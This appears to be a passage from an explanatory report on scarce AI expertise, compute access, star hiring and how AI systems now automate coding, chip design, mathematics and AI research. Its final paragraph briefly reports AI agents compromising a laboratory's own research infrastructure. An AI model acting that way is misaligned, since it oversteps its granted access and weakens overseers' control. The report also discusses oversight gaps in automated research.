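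ByteDance is a less encouraging example. Zhu Wenjia, the first head of its model group, was a senior engineer with long experience in search, recommendation and advertising, but he had never trained a large language model. In 2025 the company replaced him with Wu Yonghui, who had worked on Gemini at Google. 华尔街见闻 concludes that the job needs someone who has done it before. One replacement is weak evidence for this, because companies change managers for many reasons.

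Chip engineers usually take longer to train. The times below are rough, and those for chip work are typical values rather than survey results.

| Work | Usual preparation | Time to learn the job | Time to see the result of one full attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small machine learning experiments | A quantitative degree or programming experience | Six to nine months | Hours or days |
| Leading a frontier training run | Experience of smaller runs | Three to four years | Months |
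| Designing a chip | A degree in electrical engineering, often a master's | One or two complete projects | Two to three years |
| Developing a manufacturing process | A science or engineering degree, often a doctorate | Several years in a factory | About three months |

The last column explains much of the difference. Someone who trains small models can make a hundred mistakes in a year and learn from each, while a chip designer may see only four finished chips in a decade. TSMC sent American engineers to Taiwan for 12 to 18 months before they worked at its Arizona factory, even though they already had degrees. If a shortage of chip designers or process engineers did hold back AI, higher pay would relieve it more slowly than it would relieve a shortage of machine learning researchers.

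Even three to four years of training is slow compared with the growth of the companies. Suppose each person who can lead a frontier run trains one newcomer at a time, and each newcomer takes three and a half years to learn. The group then doubles every three and a half years, growing by about 22% a year. If each person trains two newcomers at a time, it grows by 37% a year. Anthropic's workforce grew 5.6-fold in 21 months. A company growing at that speed has to hire experienced leaders from its competitors or give the work to people with less experience. This would raise pay for experienced leaders even if plenty of talented people were learning.

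### Practice needs a cluster

The time it takes to gain experience depends on access to chips as well as on ability. At $2 per chip-hour, using eight accelerators for three months costs about $35,000, which a university or even a determined individual might be able to pay. Using 10,000 of them for one month costs

10,000 × 720 hours × $2 = $14.4 million.

Few employers will pay for a large computing job just to let somebody practise, so people mostly learn to run these jobs by getting a place on a real one.

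Liu Yu, a former research director at the Chinese company SenseTime, shows how valuable experience with large training runs can be. In 2024 he used more than 4,000 accelerators to train models, when people who had trained on even 1,000 were rare in China. So many investors approached him when he left to found a company that he turned most of them away, according to 华尔街见闻. Some young researchers in China now choose a start-up over a better-paid job at a large company because they want to work on the core training of a leading model, as one would expect if they lack that experience.

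By 2026, Chinese recruiters were looking for people who had trained models on 10,000 chips, so Liu's experience from 2024 would no longer stand out. The most experienced people will be scarce as long as the largest clusters keep growing, because hardly anyone can have used a cluster that has just opened.

DeepSeek is the best evidence that access to chips matters more than rare ability. The hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the United States restricted their export, so his staff had chips to learn on. He said in 2024 that the world's top 50 people in the field might not be in China, but that his company could perhaps develop such people itself. He hired mainly recent graduates of Chinese universities. However, DeepSeek could choose the best from a very large number of graduates, so its success does not show that average graduates would do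 as well with the same chips.

### Do a few stars make the difference?

If a handful of researchers determine which company leads, the ranking should change when they switch companies. Meta's recruitment in 2025 looks like a good test because its Llama 4 models had disappointed that spring and it then hired dozens of well-known people within months. Meta has since partly caught up. 凤凰网 describes Meta's recent models as competitive, and in September 2026 the company launched Muse, an agent that can shop and send emails for its users. But in November, Artificial Analysis gave Meta's Muse Wonder model 44 points on its index of model ability, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

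The recovery cannot be credited to the new researchers alone. Meta's capital spending rose from $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025, so they arrived along with many new chips. Meta also recruited these stars after an unusually poor result, and a company often does better after such a result, whoever it hires. The remaining gap doesn't prove that the stars failed either, since Meta might have fallen further behind without them.

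Tulloch announced that he was leaving Meta the day after the Muse launch. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reports that he had been waiting for it to succeed. When people time their exits like this, comparing a company's results before and after they leave can mislead, because a weaker year might have followed the launch anyway.

In August 2024, Google brought back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, through a $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI, the chatbot company he had co-founded. He helped to lead Google's Gemini models, then left for OpenAI in June 2026. His was one of two high-profile departures from Google DeepMind within a week, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

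Google's $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI paid for more than Noam Shazeer's return. It also gave Google rights to the company's technology, as Quartz (2026) notes, and brought back his co-founder Daniel De Freitas and part of the research team, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint*. Gemini improved a great deal while Shazeer was there, but Google also had its own accelerators, hundreds of other researchers and two other leaders on the project, so nobody outside Google can tell how much of the improvement was due to him. It is too early to judge his effect on OpenAI, because models released within a few months of his arrival would rest mostly on work begun before he came.

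Many of the moves also offset one another. In August 2026 Luke Metz left OpenAI for Meta and Barret Zoph left it for Google. Jeff Dean left Google the same month to found a company with three other senior researchers. With so many people moving at once, nobody can tell from a company's next model what any one of them was worth.

For *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (2004), Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria followed 1,052 leading stock analysts at American investment banks. Those who changed employers did about 20% worse on average and had not fully recovered five years later, which suggests that their success had depended partly on their old colleagues and resources. If this also holds for AI researchers, a company that hires a star without the surrounding team may overpay.

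Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang came closer to an experiment in *Superstar Extinction* (2010). They studied 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active, so the timing had nothing to do with how well their research was going. The dead scientists' collaborators produced 5–8% less, adjusted for quality, and their output stayed lower. Biologists with separate laboratories may depend on each other less than people who train one model together. But even an effect of this size, applied to $2 billion of research compute, would be worth $100 million to $160 million a year. A company could therefore have good reason to pay a star an enormous sum even if it would make almost as much progress without that person.

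## AI systems that do the skilled work themselves

When a star researcher changes employers, the new company gains a skill that the old one usually loses. An AI system with the same skill can work on thousands of projects at once, as long as there are enough chips to run it. By late 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at some leading laboratories and doing a growing part of the research, although they were much better at some skills than others.

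### Programming

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, used to be written mostly in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to release memory by hand. Mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes, but Bun's creator, Sumner, thought a rewrite would take three engineers about a year. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did it in 11 days with an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5, which he could use because Anthropic had bought Bun.

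Sumner spent about three hours working out with the model how to translate common Zig patterns into Rust, and the model turned the results into a guide. He tried the guide on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one copy of the model wrote the Rust version and at least two others looked for mistakes. The reviewing copies saw only the new code, without the reasoning behind it. Within minutes the copies were undoing one another's work, so Sumner forbade the commands that caused this. At the peak, about 64 copies were working at once.

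None of the new code ran at first. The copies worked through the compiler's error messages and then the failing tests, cutting the number of failing test files from 972 to 23 in two days. Every test passed soon afterwards. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, compared with roughly $400,000 a year for three typical American developers. Sumner later found 19 new faults, all since fixed. Anthropic's own coding tool has run on the new version since June, and Willison (2026) notes that it starts 10% faster on Linux but that hardly anyone noticed the change.

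The project depended on a test suite that made more than a million checks and worked no matter which language Bun was written in, so the copies could always find out whether their code was right. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading their output. When something went wrong, he changed the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand.

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, also used AI to rebuild the program that runs its Copilot agent. The new version has more than 800,000 lines of Rust and took about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, which Engineer's Codex published in November 2026. One engineer did most of the work with support from a team. He put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

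The laboratories use AI in their everyday programming too. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. At Google, AI systems generate half of new code (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, 2026). But people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that OpenAI estimated would take a person four to eight hours.

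### Performance engineering

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better programs by trial and error. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a test that gives each version a score. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks an earlier version from a database, along with a few others that scored well.
2. Google's Gemini models propose changes. A smaller model produces many ideas quickly, and a larger one produces fewer but better ones.
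3. The system runs the changed program and scores it, starting with cheap tests so that bad ideas fail early.
4. It saves promising versions in the database, which keeps some variety so that the search does not get stuck on one approach.

Google used AlphaEvolve to find better ways to split large matrices for a kernel used to train Gemini. The engineers collected matrix sizes from real use, let AlphaEvolve tune the program on half of them, and measured the result on the other half. The kernel became 23% faster on average, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. AlphaEvolve did the tuning in days, while engineers had taken months to tune such kernels.

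Running 23% faster cuts the kernel's running time by about 19% (1 − 1 ÷ 1.23). If that saved 1% of total training time, the kernel accounted for only about 5% of the total, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%.

Later models have improved quickly at this kind of work. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

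Gains of 52-fold are unlikely in a frontier training run, because its code already runs much closer to the chips' limits. AI may therefore relieve the shortage of performance engineers just as the largest gains from their work are running out, although each new chip creates more work for them.

### Chip design

AI tools have helped with chip layout for several years. Synopsys, which makes design software, sells a program that runs the usual layout tools many times with different settings and learns which settings give small, fast and efficient circuits.

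Google went further with a system it later called AlphaChip. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues reported in *Nature* that it could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, with results as good as or better than those of human engineers. It places one block at a time, and training rewards it for the finished layout:

reward = −(wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density)

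The weights λ and γ set how much it matters when wires or parts are too crowded in one area. Training on earlier chips was supposed to make the system better at new ones, as experience does for an engineer.

Other specialists disputed the results. In 2023 Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method as far as they could from public information. They found that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, often did better. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that the test was unfair because Kahng's group had not first trained the method on earlier chips and had used far less computing power. *Nature* let the paper stand with an addendum. Google says AlphaChip shortened the wires in three generations of its TPU by 3% to 6% compared with human layouts. But outsiders cannot repeat the original comparison,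 because Google has not released the chip designs.

Even if Google is right, AlphaChip speeds up only part of one stage of the work. By 2026 AI systems could attempt several stages in a row. The start-up Verkor described an agent that turned a 219-word specification into the complete layout of a simple processor in 12 hours. But the layout was for an academic model of a manufacturing process that no factory uses, so nobody could make the chip. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 designed three working electronic devices from scratch, but an electronic device can be built from existing chips. An accelerator is far more complicated, and its designers still have to wait about three months for a factory to make it.

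### Mathematics and physics

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, that is about 880,000 hours of work, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person.

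Who had the main idea is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster told Live Science that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work he was doing with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies this. If Buckmaster is right, people chose the method and the agents did the enormous amount of work needed to carry it out.

Two months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 had solved two open problems in black hole physics. It had also formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, writing it in a form that a computer can check line by line. A human project at Imperial College London had begun the same task in 2024 with five years of funding. Few people understand mathematics as advanced as Greg Yang's work on copying settings between models, so a laboratory could gain a lot from AI systems that can develop such theories.

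### AI research

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has produced the most detailed outside assessment of AI's effect on AI research. A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal test results, compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, which faster growth in training compute did not explain. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

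The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the tests. It falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In August, Anthropic had publicly put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report.

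Anthropic's engineers added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median answer was that people produced about four times as much with AI as without it, though Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. METR estimates a gain of about two times in overall progress. These figures cover different dates and measure different things, but the gains are smaller in the measures closer to actual progress. Progress also depends on good ideas and the chips to test them, which do not increase in proportion to the amount of code written.

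Chan and colleagues divide AI research into four stages. Reports from Anthropic and OpenAI show how people and AI systems now share the work in each:

| Stage | What AI systems do | What people still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing ideas | Suggest experiments and next steps | Decide which problems matter and which ideas get more resources |
| Designing experiments | Write most of the code | Set the goal and decide how to measure success |
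| Running experiments | Monitor runs and fix broken infrastructure | Allocate compute and decide when to stop or pause |
| Analysing results | Look for patterns and causes | Decide which results to trust |

In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents outscored human researchers on a problem for which people had provided the question and the scoring. The problem was how to train a strong model with help from a weaker one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 100% meant it did as well as it would if trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. A group of Claude agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

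AI systems' judgment is improving too, though it is harder to measure. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed its models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, judged the answers. It preferred the best November 2025 model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the best April 2026 model's suggestion 64% of the time. Because the test included only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, the models may still be worse than researchers in typical cases.

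At OpenAI, only a tiny share of the text that agents produce concerns high-level planning. This is weak evidence that people still set the direction, because an important decision may take one sentence while the code to carry it out takes thousands of lines. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that models already excelled at routine research engineering but had not yet produced a new idea on the scale of the Transformer, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*.

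AI systems also cannot yet run the whole process. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 rated the model well below the company's researchers and engineers at AI research and development. METR (2026) found the model's successor, Mythos 5.2, substantially better at tasks with checkable results, but still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate that work.

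### What copying does to a shortage

Training someone to lead a frontier run takes three to four years, while starting another copy of a model takes moments. Once an AI system learns a skill, the limit on that work can therefore shift from the number of trained people to the number of chips. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000, which exceeds the median American software developer's earnings.

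Some kinds of help already seem less scarce. Several OpenAI teams held regular sessions to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as AI agents took over this work, and one team stopped holding them.

The owner of a model can still decide who uses its skills. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic restricts the use of Claude Fable 5 for developing frontier models. A rival may therefore have enough money and chips but no access to the best automated researcher.

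### A project that is 90% automated

Suppose it takes 100 working days to develop and test a new training method. Of these, 50 go on writing code, 25 on running experiments and 15 on analysing them. The other 10 go on choosing the question and deciding whether to believe the answer. AI systems take over everything except those last 10 days. If they work s times as fast as people, the project takes 10 + 90 ÷ s days:

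| Speed of the AI systems | Length of the project | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times human speed | 19 days | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 10.9 days | 9.2 times |
| Unlimited | 10 days | 10 times |

Once the AI systems work at 100 times human speed, making them another ten times faster saves less than a day. Halving the 10 days of human work would save five days. The limit on the speedup falls if automation creates new work for people. If somebody needs another 10 days to check the AI systems' code, the 100-day project can be at most five times faster.

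Any remaining step can become the limit in this way, including one that needs no people. If the project includes 20 days of waiting for chips to finish a training run, faster programming will not shorten that wait.

### Where the limit may move

In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the number of chips assigned to certain experiments on that model fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. This suggests that researchers were short of chips, since more of them would probably have stood idle if researchers had been running out of things to try. OpenAI names compute as a limit that may become more important as others ease. It also reports that researchers are running more experiments than ever, although its supply of compute has grown a lot as well.

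The need for people to check work limits AI development wherever computers cannot do the checking. Anthropic expects human review to slow development if people cannot read code as quickly as Claude writes it. The company already uses Claude to review some code. In a test on old code, it found that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. Chan and colleagues warn of a growing gap between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automated researchers produce more for people to check, and people who no longer do the work may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

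Research has sped up a great deal in fields where computers can check every answer. One public table lists the largest known networks for 126 combinations of maximum links per point and maximum steps between any two points. DeBardeleben counts 192 new records in the table between January and early October 2026, covering 80 of the combinations. The records coincide with the arrival of AI-assisted search, though incomplete reporting in earlier years makes the increase hard to measure.

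When ideas are easier to produce than to test, judgment about what to test becomes more valuable. AI systems can help rank ideas, but DeBardeleben points out that all the projects on a list may look promising yet rest on the same mistaken assumption. He suggests reserving some experiments for testing assumptions. An AI laboratory has the same problem when it tests hundreds of automated suggestions on small models and none of the tests shows what would happen at full scale.

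### Economic models of automated research

Tadepalli, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a more general version of the 90% example. If AI systems can do a share α of the tasks in research, and there is unlimited compute to run them, research effort can rise at most by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − α))^(1 ÷ (1 − σ)).

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is zero, every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions, and automating 90% of them gives a limit of ten. With a σ of 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses in his calculations, the limit is about 370, because a laboratory with abundant AI labour can change its mix of work. For example, it could analyse each experiment far more thoroughly, so that the researcher gets more out of each decision.

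A laboratory needs an enormous amount of compute to get near such a ceiling. In the same model, total research effort cannot exceed the human labour plus the AI labour that the available chips can supply. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays would raise its research effort to at most 4.1 times what its staff could do alone, no matter how many tasks the agents could handle.

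Tadepalli therefore looks at both how many of the tasks AI systems can do and how much work they get out of each chip. For each, he estimates how many times it doubles when the total research done so far doubles. AI progress can keep accelerating without more chips or people only if both numbers are above 1. His central estimate is 3.45 for the range of tasks but only 1.07 for the work per chip, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of his simulations, and in 80% of them the work per chip was the tighter limit.

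Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of model ability would have to speed up AI research by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. Reports from engineers suggest a speedup of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. By this estimate, AI research had not reached the threshold by September 2026, though the speedup per point seemed to be rising.

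They also describe how an acceleration could begin and then stall. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute by a factor of 100 reduces the total to 50.5% of what it was, so the same chips can train just under twice as many models. Further progress then depends on the other process. AI systems might also become very good at optimizing AI research while improving slowly at other useful work.

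Neither estimate is conclusive, because Tadepalli leaves out the compute needed for experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues rely on engineers' reports of their own productivity. But both suggest that having enough automated researchers would not by itself guarantee runaway progress.

### The pace of organizations

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that how fast AI affects the world will depend more on human and organizational change than on the models' ability. They still expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones.

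METR's estimate of a doubled pace applies only to well-defined tasks, which fits the concern about open-ended work. However, AI agents are improving at open-ended work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often they complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Anthropic reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the index appeared in October 2025.

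Organizations can also change quickly. In early 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents only modestly, but by August used them every day. AI laboratories are unusually well placed to adopt AI, though, because their staff understand the technology and do most of their work on computers. Hospitals and courts may take much longer to reorganize, so the argument could hold for them even while AI research speeds up.

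The laboratories have organizational limits too. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, after its agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. It had the researchers and chips to continue, but first had to make its systems secure enough for the models to work in.
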